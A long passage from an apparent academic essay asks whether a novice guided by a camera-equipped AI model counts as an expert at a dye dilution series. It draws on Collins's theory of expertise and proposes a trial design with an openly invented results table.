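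A pair that met this standard would be the best available evidence for the strong reading. But I doubt it is a good standard for a trial, because acceptance depends on status as well as competence.

BSPS's *Against Authorship* notes that early modern technicians were not credited as authors partly because they lacked the social credibility and gentlemanly independence that the scientific community expected. Collins and colleagues discuss the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, who knew a great deal relevant to managing their flocks after the Chernobyl accident. Scientists overlooked the farmers because they had framed the problem as one of isotopes, soils and vegetation. A field that rejected a novice and an AI model as a contributory expert might be making the same mistake.

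Authorship also measures something other than skill at the bench. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte repeat Collins's remark that he would be more likely than a partly trained graduate student to identify a relevant problem in gravitational-wave physics, though perhaps not to solve it. Many competent experimenters also publish nothing in a given year. Diagnosis and adaptation are better standards for a trial, because ordinary experimenters meet them and an evaluator can test them in a day or two.

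### The five arms

Goddiksen (2014), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Interdisciplinary Science Education*, writes that the usual way to test a change to a course is to try it on a suitable group of students and compare their progress with that of a control group. He adds that this works only if the teachers know what ability they want to produce and what would indicate it. For the dye series, the indicator is simple. An instrument measures the colour of each tube, and the evaluator decides beforehand how far a good series may depart from the ideal.

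One control group is not enough to judge the pair, because several things could explain its success. A better trial has five arms, all with the same written procedure and the same equipment:

- A novice works alone.
- A novice works with a text-only model, which answers questions but sees nothing. Ideally this is the same model with its camera off.
- A novice works with the seeing model.
- A novice works with a remote human expert, who watches through the same camera and speaks through the same earpiece.
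- An expert works alone.

The evaluator assigns novices to the first four arms at random. The evaluator cannot randomly assign expertise, so they also need a rule for choosing experts, such as requiring several years of regular work with the technique. Whoever scores the tubes should not know which arm each tube came from.

Experts working "alone" in the trial should still have their normal instruments. Uygun Tunç observes in *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise* that the typical scientific expert relies heavily on complex instruments and on other experts. For the same reason, the pair's reliance on a model doesn't disqualify it.

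### Three probes

Suppose everybody makes ten ordinary series. For the eleventh, the evaluator secretly swaps the water for some that is already faintly blue, so the palest tubes come out too dark. To pass, participants must identify the problem and produce a good series, and they may ask for fresh supplies. A further series with smaller tubes could test adaptation in the same way.

During the twelfth series, the student takes off the glasses after her third tube, finishes the series without help, and then makes a thirteenth from the beginning. The evaluator needs both results because the model has been keeping track of her place. If she fails the twelfth series but not the thirteenth, she may have lost count without losing any skill. In the other assisted arms, the text-only model or the remote expert stops helping at the same point.

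A different novice puts on the glasses and starts a series with the same model, which still has its record of the earlier work. This test draws on the principle that only an equal expert can replace an expert. If the newcomer does the student's part equally well, that part did not require expertise. If the results get worse, either the student had learned something or she and the model had adjusted to each other.

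### An invented example

All the figures in this table are invented. Each arm has 100 people, and each figure is the number who made a good series or, in the fault column, who passed the test with the blue water. The three rows for the seeing-model arm show three ways the same trial might turn out. People who had no helper to lose make another series.

| Arm | First series | Tenth series | Fault | After the helper leaves | New novice takes over |
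|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 40 | 56 | 4 | 57 | – |
| Novice with text-only model | 58 | 66 | 9 | 57 | 59 |
| Novice with remote expert | 92 | 95 | 78 | 66 | 91 |
| Expert alone | 96 | 97 | 84 | 97 | – |
| Novice with seeing model, outcome A | 91 | 94 | 80 | 58 | 92 |
| Novice with seeing model, outcome B | 91 | 94 | 11 | 58 | 92 |
| Novice with seeing model, outcome C | 62 | 93 | 12 | 91 | 61 |

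In outcome B, the pair is a helped novice. It does nearly as well as the experts on ordinary series, but it cannot cope with the blue water. When the glasses come off, the novices do no better than people who practised alone. A new novice does just as well with the model as the first one did, so the first novice's experience made no difference.

Outcome A is an expert-level pair. Its scores on ordinary series match those of outcome B, so a trial that stopped after the tenth series would not distinguish them. The outcomes differ on the fault, which 80 of the 100 pairs in outcome A dealt with, compared with 84 of the experts. Without the model, the novices again fall back to 58, so they had not learned to do this themselves.

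With 100 people in each arm, the 95% margin of error on the four-point gap between the experts and the pairs is about 11 points either way. The experts might be 15 points better, or the pairs might be 7 points better. About 450 people in each arm would reduce the margin to 5 points. An evaluator who wants to claim that the pair matches experts should decide before the trial how large a gap would still count as a match.

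Outcome A also closely resembles the row for novices with a remote expert. People would normally say that those novices were following an expert's instructions, not that each novice and the remote expert had become a new expert. So outcome A shows expert-level performance, but it doesn't show whether the expertise belongs to the pair or to the model, with the novice only carrying out its instructions. The case for the pair would be stronger if removing the model and replacing the novice each caused performance to fall sharply. That might happen with a pair that had worked together for months, but it is unlikely after ten series.

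In outcome C, the novice has learned. At first 62 people succeed, but 93 succeed by the tenth series, and 91 still succeed without the glasses. The new novice starts at 61, about where the first one did. This is the pattern to look for in the junior scientists who trained with LabOS for a week. They mostly fail on the fault, so they have not become experts, but they have acquired some skill of their own.

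Real results would be harder to interpret. For instance, if 75 people succeeded after the glasses came off, most of them might have learned the technique while the rest still depended on the model. The evaluator would have to check individual records, because the total for the arm wouldn't show who had learned the technique.

### What happens when an arm is missing

In outcome B, 58 of the novices who used the model could make a good series after the glasses came off, but by then so could 57 of those who worked alone, just from practice. If the trial had not included novices working alone, the evaluator might have concluded that the model had taught the technique to more than half of the novices who used it.

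Leaving out the text-only model would exaggerate the value of the camera. Novices with the seeing model beat novices alone by 51 points on the first series, but the text-only model provided 18 of those points, so the camera accounts for the other 33.

Without the remote-expert arm, nobody could tell whether the result on the fault was poor because the model failed to recognise the problem or because the faint blue didn't show up on camera. In the example, 78 people succeeded with an expert who watched through the same camera, so the camera was good enough and the weakness was in the model. If only 14 had succeeded with a remote expert, the evaluator should have suspected the camera or the difficulty of directing somebody else's hands.

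Experts' time is expensive, so evaluators will be tempted to leave out the experts working alone. Without them, evaluators have no expert result to compare with the 80 pairs that dealt with the fault in outcome A. Leaving them out could also make a model look worse than it is. If only 13 of the 100 experts had noticed the blue water and dealt with it, the 11 pairs in outcome B would have done about as well as the experts, on a fault too hard to reveal differences in skill.

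## What kind of expertise the model supplies

A remote expert who talks a novice through a dilution series draws on the experience of having made hundreds of them. A seeing model may give the same advice in the same words without ever having made one, so the ability behind its advice needs a different name. Collins and his co-workers have described several ways in which people help with work they don't do themselves, such as speaking the field's language, bringing skill from another field, or coaching.

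### Language without practice

Collins and Evans's separation principle states that a person can learn the language of a practice without taking part in it. The principle holds only for individuals, since a community could never develop a language for talking about tennis unless some of its members played. When Collins and Evans write that somebody could understand tennis without ever picking up a racket, they mean the understanding a person can show in conversation.

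The principle came out of an argument about computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers couldn't be intelligent because they had no bodies. The AI pioneer Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, who spoke fluently although she had almost no use of her body. Collins sided with Lenat about bodies in a 1996 review of a book by Dreyfus. Wittgenstein had said that people would not understand a lion that could talk, and Collins thought this was because lions live differently. Their knees don't bend as human knees do, so chairs would not figure in their language as they do in ours. But a lion cub capable of conversation, raised among people, would learn to recognise chairs and talk about them. Dreyfus and Evan Selinger, another philosopher, objected that even Madeleine had a body with a front and a back, which may be necessary but is a very small requirement.

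Collins and Evans conjectured that no language test could expose a perfect interactional expert, and called this the "strong interactional hypothesis". They didn't really believe it, and in 2007 they looked for its limits by testing people who had been blind from a very early age. To their surprise, they found none. They admit that the hypothesis is hard to prove or refute, because someone who fails may not have spent enough time among practitioners, and someone who passes may have learned from something besides talk. A seeing model that passed would do little to settle whether the hypothesis is true, since it learned from pictures as well as words.

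### The imitation game

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) describes such a test, which Collins took himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and Collins and a second physicist from the field answered them. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist. He had spent nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists, but by his own account he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

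The rules helped him. The questioner could not ask about mathematics or about personal matters such as who had supervised his PhD. The organisers also edited out signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* (2008), a review of Collins and Evans's book, objects to the ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans had argued that many physicists don't need mathematics at all. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work.

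A seeing model would benefit from different parts of the rules. It can answer many mathematical questions, so it needs no protection from them, but the bans on personal questions and style would hide what is most likely to give it away. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes the disagreement over whether language models have passed the Turing test, which grew out of the same parlour game, and whether passing is a sign of intelligence. Collins and Evans themselves deny that a person must pass an imitation game to count as an interactional expert.

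Collins played the game again in 2015, when he suspected that his expertise had faded. This time there were eight questions, and four gravitational-wave physicists scored each answer from 1 to 4. They gave Collins 25 points out of 32, compared with an average of 27 for physicists from the field, 19 for astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and 17 for social scientists who knew Collins's work. General scientific training evidently gave the astronomers little fluency in a neighbouring specialism. For the same reason, an assessor shouldn't infer from a model's good answers about biology that its answers about a particular bench technique will also be good.

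One of Collins's answers is more revealing than his score because it was out of date. Asked why anyone would build a detector underground, he thought the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity as wind altered the density of the air, and he marked the physicists down for answering differently. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem. He discovered this only after many inquiries. A model whose training ended last year is likewise out of date on any technique that has changed since, and a novice can't point this out.

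The outcome also depended on who marked the answers. Two social scientists without Collins's background gave every group between 17 and 20 points, so the real specialists did not stand out. The student is in much the same position, because she can't tell good advice from advice that is merely fluent. If she silently makes sense of a muddled instruction, the model will also seem more fluent than it is.

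### Socialising a machine

In the 1990s, Collins argued that computers could not be intelligent because nobody could socialise them. Collins and Thorne now accept that neural networks come much closer to being embedded in human societies than earlier AI did, and they think this largely explains the networks' success. They still consider the embedding incomplete.

Collins often illustrates what is missing with a paper Joseph Weber published in 1996, which linked gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. By then, Weber's early claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost all credibility. Collins asked people in the field what they made of the paper and found that he was its only reader. It looked respectable, and in 2015 the screening software of a large preprint server still let it through. Physicists had ignored it because they knew Weber's standing in the field.

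Collins and Thorne see this judgement as another product of conversations among specialists that language models have no access to. They admit that a model might happen to pick up similar criteria from patterns in the written record. But the same patterns would count against every radical idea, because almost nothing has been written about an idea when it is new. A similar problem arises on a smaller scale in a teaching laboratory, where two published recipes for a dilution series may look equally sound even though everyone who works there knows to ignore one of them.

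Collins and Thorne also tested models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant can double the chance of winning the car by switching. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 20 models what to do if the players were survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 advised switching. Fourteen people also answered, and the researchers set aside four replies as unsuitable. The other ten people all considered that a goat might be worth more than a car after an apocalypse.

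The puzzle tests whether a model notices that circumstances have changed what counts as a good result, an ability the pair needs. At the bench, an evaluator could mention in passing that the six blue tubes are for a children's display and see whether the model relaxes its tolerances. But the 20 models are old by now, and Collins and Thorne have made their explanation hard to refute. They expect later models to solve the puzzle and would attribute that to people having written about it or to developers having put the answer in. Unless every test used a puzzle that nobody had discussed, a failure would count against the model but a success would not count in its favor.

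*More problems of large language models* (2026), which builds on a 2024 paper by Collins, sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information. Some are failures of reflexivity. Collins and Thorne say that people assess their own expertise before making a claim, and that language models do not. Reflexivity may matter more than upbringing for anyone guiding a novice, because a guide has to recognise when to stop giving advice.

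If models lack access to experts' talk, somebody could give them recordings of it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested something similar with tutors. The language model GPT-4o wrote replies to students' mistakes, sometimes using guidance that a model had extracted from real tutoring conversations and sometimes using a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with expert tutors. The guidance from the conversations worked better, and imposing a structure like the one the experts had described was counterproductive. The tutors' practice was more informative than their account of it, and a language model could put that practice into words. This is good evidence about relational tacit knowledge, but weaker evidence about closed groups of specialists, who don't talk to each other as tutors talk to students.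 The scores also combined ratings of how useful, caring and human the replies were, so they didn't measure what students learned.

Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, proposes thinking of language models as collective knowledge. A model would then be more a summary of the community's knowledge than an outsider to the community. But a summary of what people wrote leaves out what they only said, so this reply works best for old techniques, which have mostly been written down.

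Other philosophers doubt that models use language in the relevant sense. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the claim in its title, but accepts that people can still get true beliefs and even knowledge from those outputs. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe and connects it with how people learn from scientific instruments. On these views, the student learns from the model roughly as she learns from a thermometer, and calling the model an interactional expert is a mistake. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, and a trial with food dye will not resolve those disagreements.

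Collins's own case is the most damaging reply to his position. He and Thorne imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists so that it could learn from their talk, as he did over 45 years. They say it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. As they point out, Collins lacks one too, and he is the standard example of an interactional expert. If he qualifies without the apprenticeship, its absence can't disqualify a model. The remaining difference is how much structured contact each has had with specialists, and people could give a model more. Collins and Thorne think doing so carelessly would be dangerous, because nobody could control what models picked up from large amounts of recorded speech.

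Collins and Evans accept that interactional expertise comes in degrees. A seeing model plausibly has a lot of it for pipetting and very little for a technique that only a handful of people have managed to get working.

Even complete fluency has a limit, which Collins met in 2000 when he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory. Barish argued that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the noise level that LIGO's four-kilometre detectors needed, and that their extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling might add noise, though he considered such noise boring rather than fundamental. Collins had asked a good question, though he could have built neither machine. Yet he concluded that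 his opinion made no difference, since Barish would act on his own judgement and take responsibility for it.

At the bench, much of what the student does depends on what the model tells her, and no one like Barish is there to hear the advice and discount it. The pair therefore gives an outsider's talk an authority that Collins thinks it should rarely have in frontier science.

### Skill from another field

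Barish was himself new to gravitational waves. He came from particle physics and brought in Gary Sanders, who had worked with him on a detector for the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned particle accelerator. In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, Collins and Sanders (2007) argue that directors of large projects can make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done research because they combine interactional expertise with referred expertise, which they acquired in one science and apply in another.

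In *Success in scientific management* (CERN Courier, 2020), Barish recalls that LIGO was planning to use a gas laser when he arrived in 1994. Interferometer specialists were used to green light, which made it easy to line up mirrors on a bench. Barish was a particle physicist and used to beams he couldn't see, so he didn't mind that the most promising solid-state lasers emitted infrared. He switched to those and recruited three groups that specialised in them. He also moved out people who he thought would not contribute constructively in the longer term.

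Collins and colleagues later divided referred expertise into two kinds, and Barish's decisions seem to illustrate both. His choice of laser is an example of technical referred expertise, which depends on knowing the new field's language. His decisions about staff are closer to referred discrimination, which is judgement about scientists rather than about science. An experienced manager knows that advocates of an approach often insist that it is simple and ready to use and that rival ideas won't work. The manager also knows when to discount such claims, and can use that skill in a new field without having learned its language.

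The Physics World reviewer thinks referred expertise is worth more than Collins and Evans allowed. In his view, a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game. If he is right, fluency alone is worth less than it seems, and it matters whether a seeing model has expertise from another field to apply.

The model has no field of its own at the bench, and its best candidate for one is programming. A model that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is practising a skill and getting feedback when it is wrong. Some of its skill at tracing faults may carry over from a program to a row of tubes. But that would need testing, because a programmer can usually restart a failed program from the same point, whereas the student can't unmix the dye. Referred discrimination is a worse fit, because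 managers learn whom to discount by finding out later who was right, and a model that works with a new student every afternoon seldom gets that feedback.

A model trained on laboratory video could learn what skilled work looks like, including details that technicians never mention, assuming it can make out what the recordings show. This would not fill the gap, because the model would be watching the work without practising it, as Ribeiro's steelworks interpreters did. The technician on film fills the tube the same way whatever the model would have done, so the model never gets a bad result from its own actions.

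Recordings of experts also contain few beginners' mistakes. In *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026), researchers generated artificial records of an expert doing a task alone and of an expert stepping in when a novice went wrong. Language models trained on the interactions performed better in situations that an expert alone would be unlikely to get into. The student who goes back to the wrong tube is in that kind of situation.

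This task was much simpler than work at a wet bench. If the result holds there, the most useful training footage would show people teaching. A model trained on it would learn more about how to correct someone's pipetting than about how to pipette. A model that instructed thousands of novices and learned from how their tubes turned out would also be practicing coaching.

### The coach who never played

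Collins and Evans class sports coaches who never played as special interactional experts, people who have no contributory expertise in a field but make a particular effort to engage with it. The class also includes sociologists and high-level journalists. Classing these coaches this way follows from the separation principle, since they have learned the players' language without playing the sport.

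That describes the coach's relation to tennis but not the coaching itself. Collins and Evans write that members of this class learn a language to help different language communities interact. That purpose fits a journalist who explains physics to the public, but not a coach, who is trying to improve a player's serve.

In the later paper, Collins and colleagues try to list every way of contributing to a technical decision, from contributory expertise to whistle-blowing, but their tables have no row for coaching. Collins and Evans are unsure whether to call the managers of technical projects special interactional experts or contributory experts who use referred expertise, and say the choice doesn't matter very much.

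For coaches, as with dye dilutions, it helps to specify the field of expertise. Coaching is also a practice that people do well or badly and improve at with experience, and much of what they know is tacit. A coach who never played can be an interactional expert in tennis and a contributory expert in coaching tennis. The evidence for the coach's contributory expertise is that players get better.

An assessor can use this to judge the model. In outcome C of the invented trial, the novices kept what they had gained, so the model had coached them. In outcome B, it had only prompted them. Prompting may be enough for someone who only wants six good tubes, but it is a different ability from coaching.

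People don't normally call a coach and an athlete one expert. They say that the athlete won and that the coach prepared her well. If the two stop working together, she can still play and the coach can train someone else, so each evidently had a skill of their own.

A student working with a model is in a weaker position than an athlete working with a coach, because the athlete already has the bodily skill. If a coach tells a tennis player that she is dropping her shoulder, she can feel the drop and adjust her serve. A beginner may understand the same remark and still not know what to do with her arm. If the coach cannot play either, even very accurate observation is unlikely to produce good tennis.

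The dye series is an easier case because the student could count, follow a sequence and tell dark blue from pale blue before she saw a pipette. Her mistake with the third tube was about what to do next, and the model can correct that kind of mistake, as a coach who has never played can. It can help much less when the student knows exactly what to do but can't get her thumb to make the movement.

The model is best described as a coach who never played. It has partial interactional expertise in an established technique. It may also have contributory expertise in coaching, if novices do improve under it, but it has little expertise from other fields to apply. None of this amounts to contributory expertise in making dilutions, so if the pair has that, it must come from what the novice adds or from how the two work together. An assessor will learn little about this by quizzing the model on pipetting,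 where it would probably do well. They would learn more by giving the model a succession of beginners, some of them clumsy, and watching how it handles mistakes that no expert would make.

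## What the novice supplies

If the model is a coach who never played, the novice supplies the hands, but she also does a good deal more in an afternoon. Describing her only as a pair of hands would make her no different from a robot arm.

### Besides movement

She adds some sensations that a camera doesn't record. She feels the plunger stick, or the tip wobble because she hasn't pushed it on firmly. She notices that the water is warm from standing on the windowsill, and that one tube smells faintly of vinegar. The model benefits only if she mentions these things, and a beginner doesn't know how a plunger should feel. She does a little better after a few tubes, because she can say that one felt different from the last.

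She also brings the competence of an ordinary adult. In an abstract on Cardiff University's publications page, Collins uses the term "ubiquitous tacit knowledge" for abilities that everyone in a society has, such as speaking its language. When the model tells the student to draw from the second tube, she counts from the end where she started, finishes the movement she is making and doesn't knock over the rack. A programmer would have to specify most of this for a robot arm. This competence contributes a lot, but people overlook it because nearly everyone has it. For the same reason, it gives her no specialized expertise, and another novice would bring it too.

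The student can also ask, doubt or stop. Collins (2010), in *Humans not Instruments*, argues that instruments are not on a par with people in making scientific knowledge, even in something as simple as accepting a reading. At the bench, the student is the one who accepts it. So far she has accepted everything, but she needs no training to refuse to fill a cracked tube or to ask why the model has given the same instruction twice. An evaluator could plant a few harmless bad instructions, some absurd and some subtly wrong, and count how many she questions. If she questions only the absurd ones, she is contributing common sense, and if she questions none, it is about right to describe her as a pair of hands.

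### Repairing the machine

Collins (1990) argued in *Artificial Experts* that machines owe many of their abilities to the way people fit them into social life. A machine can pass for one of us if we help it out or overlook its mistakes. Suppose the student wants to share ten millilitres of dye equally among three tubes. Her calculator shows 3.3333333, and she sets the pipette to 3.3. Although she decided that the problem was a division and knew how many of the threes to ignore, she says that the calculator worked it out.

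Collins calls such machines "social prostheses" in a passage quoted on the software-testing site DevelopSense. A replacement heart doesn't do exactly what the original did, so the rest of the body compensates. Similarly, when a computer replaces a person, the people around it make up for what it does differently. Testing the machine therefore means judging whether those people can and will compensate.

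If Collins is right, the same machine should look more competent when its users know more. Suppose the model tells the student to mix one part from each tube with ten parts of water to make the next. A tenfold dilution needs only nine parts of water, because the part she adds counts towards the ten. A technician would add nine out of habit, and might well report afterwards that the model had talked her through the series perfectly. The student adds ten, so each tube is an eleventh as strong as the one before, and after five steps the last tube has only 62% of the strength it should have. Nobody at the bench notices, because that tube would look almost clear even at the right strength.

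Developers who try out a model on their own experienced staff may therefore be measuring the staff's repairs along with the model's advice.

A novice can repair some of the model's mistakes without knowing the field. If she hears "cap the fifth tube" while holding the fourth, she can usually work out which tube is meant, as she could with any speaker. She also needs only common sense to reject an instruction to pour twenty millilitres into a tube marked fifteen. She can't repair a mistake that looks like normal practice. The extra part of water is a borderline case, because she could catch it with school arithmetic if she thought to check. Novices have very different backgrounds, and an engineer who has never held a pipette might have caught it, so a trial should record what its novices already knew.

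Novices can also change instructions that were already correct. If the model tells the student to let a tube stand for five minutes and nothing seems to be happening, she may decide that one minute is enough.

Collins pressed the point about repair against Clark in Collins, Clark and Shrager (2008), *Keeping the collectivity in mind?* Clark had described brains and tools as dovetailing. Collins objected that both halves of a dovetail joint fit each other, whereas his word processor did nothing to fit him, and he had to sort out any problems that arose when he used it. Clark accepted that the relationship was lopsided but denied that this mattered. Borrowing an example from Chalmers, he argued that a person could lose the visual cortex, which handles sight, and still be the same person, but that while it works it is part of the machinery of that person's mind.

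Clark is right if the question is only where the system ends, but Collins's point is more useful for deciding whose competence produced the result. If the technician quietly corrects ten parts to nine, the good series is partly evidence of her competence, however tightly she and the model are joined.

The word processor is also a dated example. If the student asks about "the red one" while pointing at a blue tube, a seeing model has a fair chance of working out what she means, and it can catch her when she reaches for the wrong tube. The model now repairs her mistakes about the technique, while she repairs its mistakes about the room. But neither is well placed to catch the model's mistakes about the technique.

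The student might catch more of the model's errors if she knew when to be suspicious. Collins and Evans described a similar problem in 2008 with Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path in tennis and cricket. According to their abstract, viewers can take the reconstruction for exactly what happened because the system doesn't make its measurement errors obvious. They wanted Hawk-Eye to show how certain its reconstruction was. A model that says only "the level is at the line" has the same defect. If it added "but I can't see the line well," the student would have a reason to look for herself.

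### Simple and complex division of labour

Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of division of labour between specialists who can't do each other's jobs. In a complex one, the specialists succeed only if they understand each other's practical work, whereas in a simple one each can do their part without that understanding.

Which kind a task needs depends on the actions involved. In *The New Orthodoxy*, Collins explains two terms he introduced with the philosopher Martin Kusch. Someone can copy a *mimeomorphic* action, such as punching a given number into a telephone, just by reproducing the visible behaviour. A *polimorphic* action, such as greeting people, requires different behaviour in different social situations. Someone who repeated a greeting identically every time would soon seem to be joking or being rude. People can copy mimeomorphic behaviour without belonging to the society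 it comes from. Birdwatchers use bird calls to get results without knowing what it is like to be a bird, and the student can press a plunger on command in a similar way.

A novice who only obeys is in a simple division of labour with the model, like the fuel driver with the laboratory. On this account, that is enough for actions that can be done the same way each time. Most steps in the dye series are like this, but judging whether the tubes are even enough for the chemist is not. Collins and Evans are cautious about even the simple kind of division, which they say works "at least, in theory". They add that coordination without common understanding succeeds much less often than people used to think.

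Bicycle riding shows why the test needs tightening. Collins classes balancing as mimeomorphic, since a machine with gyroscopes and feedback can do it, and riding in traffic as polimorphic, because the conventions in China differ from those in America. Yet nobody learns to balance by obeying instructions, because on Earth the bicycle falls too fast for the rider to follow them. Collins says that on an asteroid where gravity is so weak that the bicycle falls very slowly, a person could follow rules for balancing as if assembling flat-pack furniture.

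So a beginner who follows every instruction may still be unable to do something a machine can easily copy. Finding the right tube is like riding on the asteroid, because the student can take as long as she likes, but releasing the plunger smoothly is more like riding on Earth. Obedience is enough only when the action is mimeomorphic and the novice's body can already do it, or can do it slowly enough to follow directions. If she fails because her body can't yet do it, she needs practice, but if she doesn't know what counts as good enough, she needs to spend time with people who use the tubes.

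A complex division of labour doesn't require the student and the model to have the same abilities. Collins and Evans point out that men and women mostly coordinate their lives successfully, although some of that coordination depends on experiences they can't share. They learn enough about each other by talking. For the student and the model, this would mean that the student understands what the camera can't capture and holds a tube up to it before asking a question. The model would have to understand what beginners find difficult, which recordings of experts rarely show.

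An evaluator could check which kind of division a pair has. Halfway through a series, and out of the model's hearing, the evaluator tells the student that the chemist cares only about the two palest tubes. The student is coordinating her work with the model's if she passes this on and takes more care over those two tubes, but only obeying if she carries on as before until the model tells her otherwise. One message wouldn't prove much, because a polite person may pass on anything, so it would be better to try several, including some she ought to ignore.

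### Speaking someone else's words

Psychologists have studied people who act on somebody else's thinking, though in speech rather than bench work. Stanley Milgram invented the *cyranoid*, a person who speaks words that another person supplies in real time. The name comes from Cyrano de Bergerac, who composes love speeches for a handsomer man. In one of Milgram's pilot studies, 11- and 12-year-old boys answered teachers' questions with words he fed them through hidden earpieces, and the teachers didn't realise that anyone else was involved. Corti, in *Developing the cyranoid method*, replicated two of the pilots to examine this "cyranic illusion".

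The speaker uses speech shadowing, repeating words aloud while still hearing them. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) reviews research in which people could shadow speech with a lag of a few hundred milliseconds while attending to other tasks. A shadower doesn't have to understand or agree with the argument they repeat.

Corti and Gillespie then replaced the hidden person with a chatbot. They call the result an *echoborg*, a human whose words come from a computer program. Each of their three studies compared people who interacted with a chatbot through an echoborg with people who did so through a text screen.

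In the first study, participants were interrogators in a Turing test, trying to tell the chatbot from a human. Having a person speak the chatbot's words did not improve its chance of passing, but interrogators rated it as more human-like. In the second, participants had to decide whether the other party was producing a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. Those who met an echoborg were more likely to think it was pretending. In the third, nobody told participants that a chatbot was involved. The vast majority of those who met an echoborg did not sense they were talking to a machine, unlike those who used the screen.

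The speaker's body changed how listeners judged the chatbot's answers, especially when they weren't looking for a machine, but it didn't improve the answers themselves. The chatbots were much weaker than current models, so bad answers gave them away in the Turing test. A student repeating a current model's explanation of her dye series would be much harder to catch. If a visitor hears her explain it fluently, with the tubes in her hand, he will probably think she understands it. An evaluator should therefore ask her to explain the series with the earpiece out.

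The studies provide much less evidence about bodily work. Echoborgs succeed because shadowers are already expert speakers, and nobody has to tell them where to put their tongues. The equivalent at the bench would be an experienced technician who obeyed every instruction without thinking. A novice is closer to someone trying to shadow a language she can't pronounce. The two tasks also have different standards of success, since an echoborg only has to convince a listener, while a novice has to get the right amount of dye into the tube.

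Corti and Gillespie (2016) had participants talk with the chatbot Cleverbot, either on a text screen or through a person who spoke its words aloud. Only some participants knew that a program was producing the words. Participants were less likely to try to repair a misunderstanding when they used the screen, and also when they knew that the words came from a program.

This result may not contradict Collins's claim that users are always repairing machines. He includes cases where people silently make sense of what a machine produces or let a mistake go, whereas Corti and Gillespie studied attempts to correct misunderstandings in conversation. People who stopped trying may have expected less of a program. Either way, the result suggests that the student, who knows that the voice in her ear belongs to a model, may be less inclined to ask "do you mean the second tube?" than she would be with a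 remote expert. That would be a problem, because asking is the best repair available to somebody who doesn't know the field. But Cleverbot often talked nonsense, and people may be readier to question a model that usually answers sensibly.

### What practice changes

The claim that the pair is an expert concerns a novice, and with practice she will eventually stop being one. If the pair works at an expert's level after six months, that may be because she has become a competent technician.

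Results from the first week can also make a model look like a worse teacher than it is. In *The New Orthodoxy*, Collins quotes Dreyfus's observation that monitoring one's own performance while learning may improve it in the long run but interferes with it in the short run. A model that keeps drawing the student's attention to her thumb could make her tubes worse today but better next month.

What a novice learns depends heavily on how the model helps. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Some used an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, and others used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of complete answers. During practice, the first group scored 48% higher than students with no AI, and the second 127% higher. In a later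 exam without AI, the first group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without it, while the second scored about the same as them. The hints largely prevented the harm, but the gains in practice didn't improve exam results.

Adults learning a technical skill showed a similar effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The gap was largest on debugging questions. That should worry anyone who hopes novices will learn to diagnose failures by working beside a model, because the model may deal with the failures they need to learn from. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who handed the task over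 to it, so the student's readiness to ask questions affects both what she learns and how today's series turns out.

Neither study involved trained manual skill, but research on surgical training offers a closer parallel. Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students to practise removing a virtual brain tumour with an automated tutor, a remote human instructor or no feedback. The students with the automated tutor performed best on the simulator's measure of expertise. This is encouraging for bodily skills, but the simulator recorded the students' movements and how hard they pressed, so the tutor could respond to things that the student at the bench can feel but her model can't see through a camera.

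People who already have a skill may lose some of it after they start working with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The system watches the video from inside the bowel and marks possible growths, so it is a narrow kind of seeing model. In examinations performed *without* the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of patients before the centres introduced the system and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could account for some of the fall.

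A pair could therefore improve for months while the novice gets worse at working alone. She might also get better at using this model, by learning where to hold the tubes and which of its warnings to ignore. The pair's scores wouldn't show that her skill was slipping, so a laboratory that relies on her should occasionally repeat the test without the glasses.

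## What passes between the camera, the model and the hands

The student can act on a correction only after video of her bench has reached the model and a message has come back. That takes time, and some of what happens at the bench never reaches the model.

### One correction in LabOS

*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two halves. One plans experiments and analyses data on a computer, and the other works at the bench through glasses that weigh less than 85 grams. The glasses display a written protocol step by step, which somebody has loaded beforehand or the software has generated.

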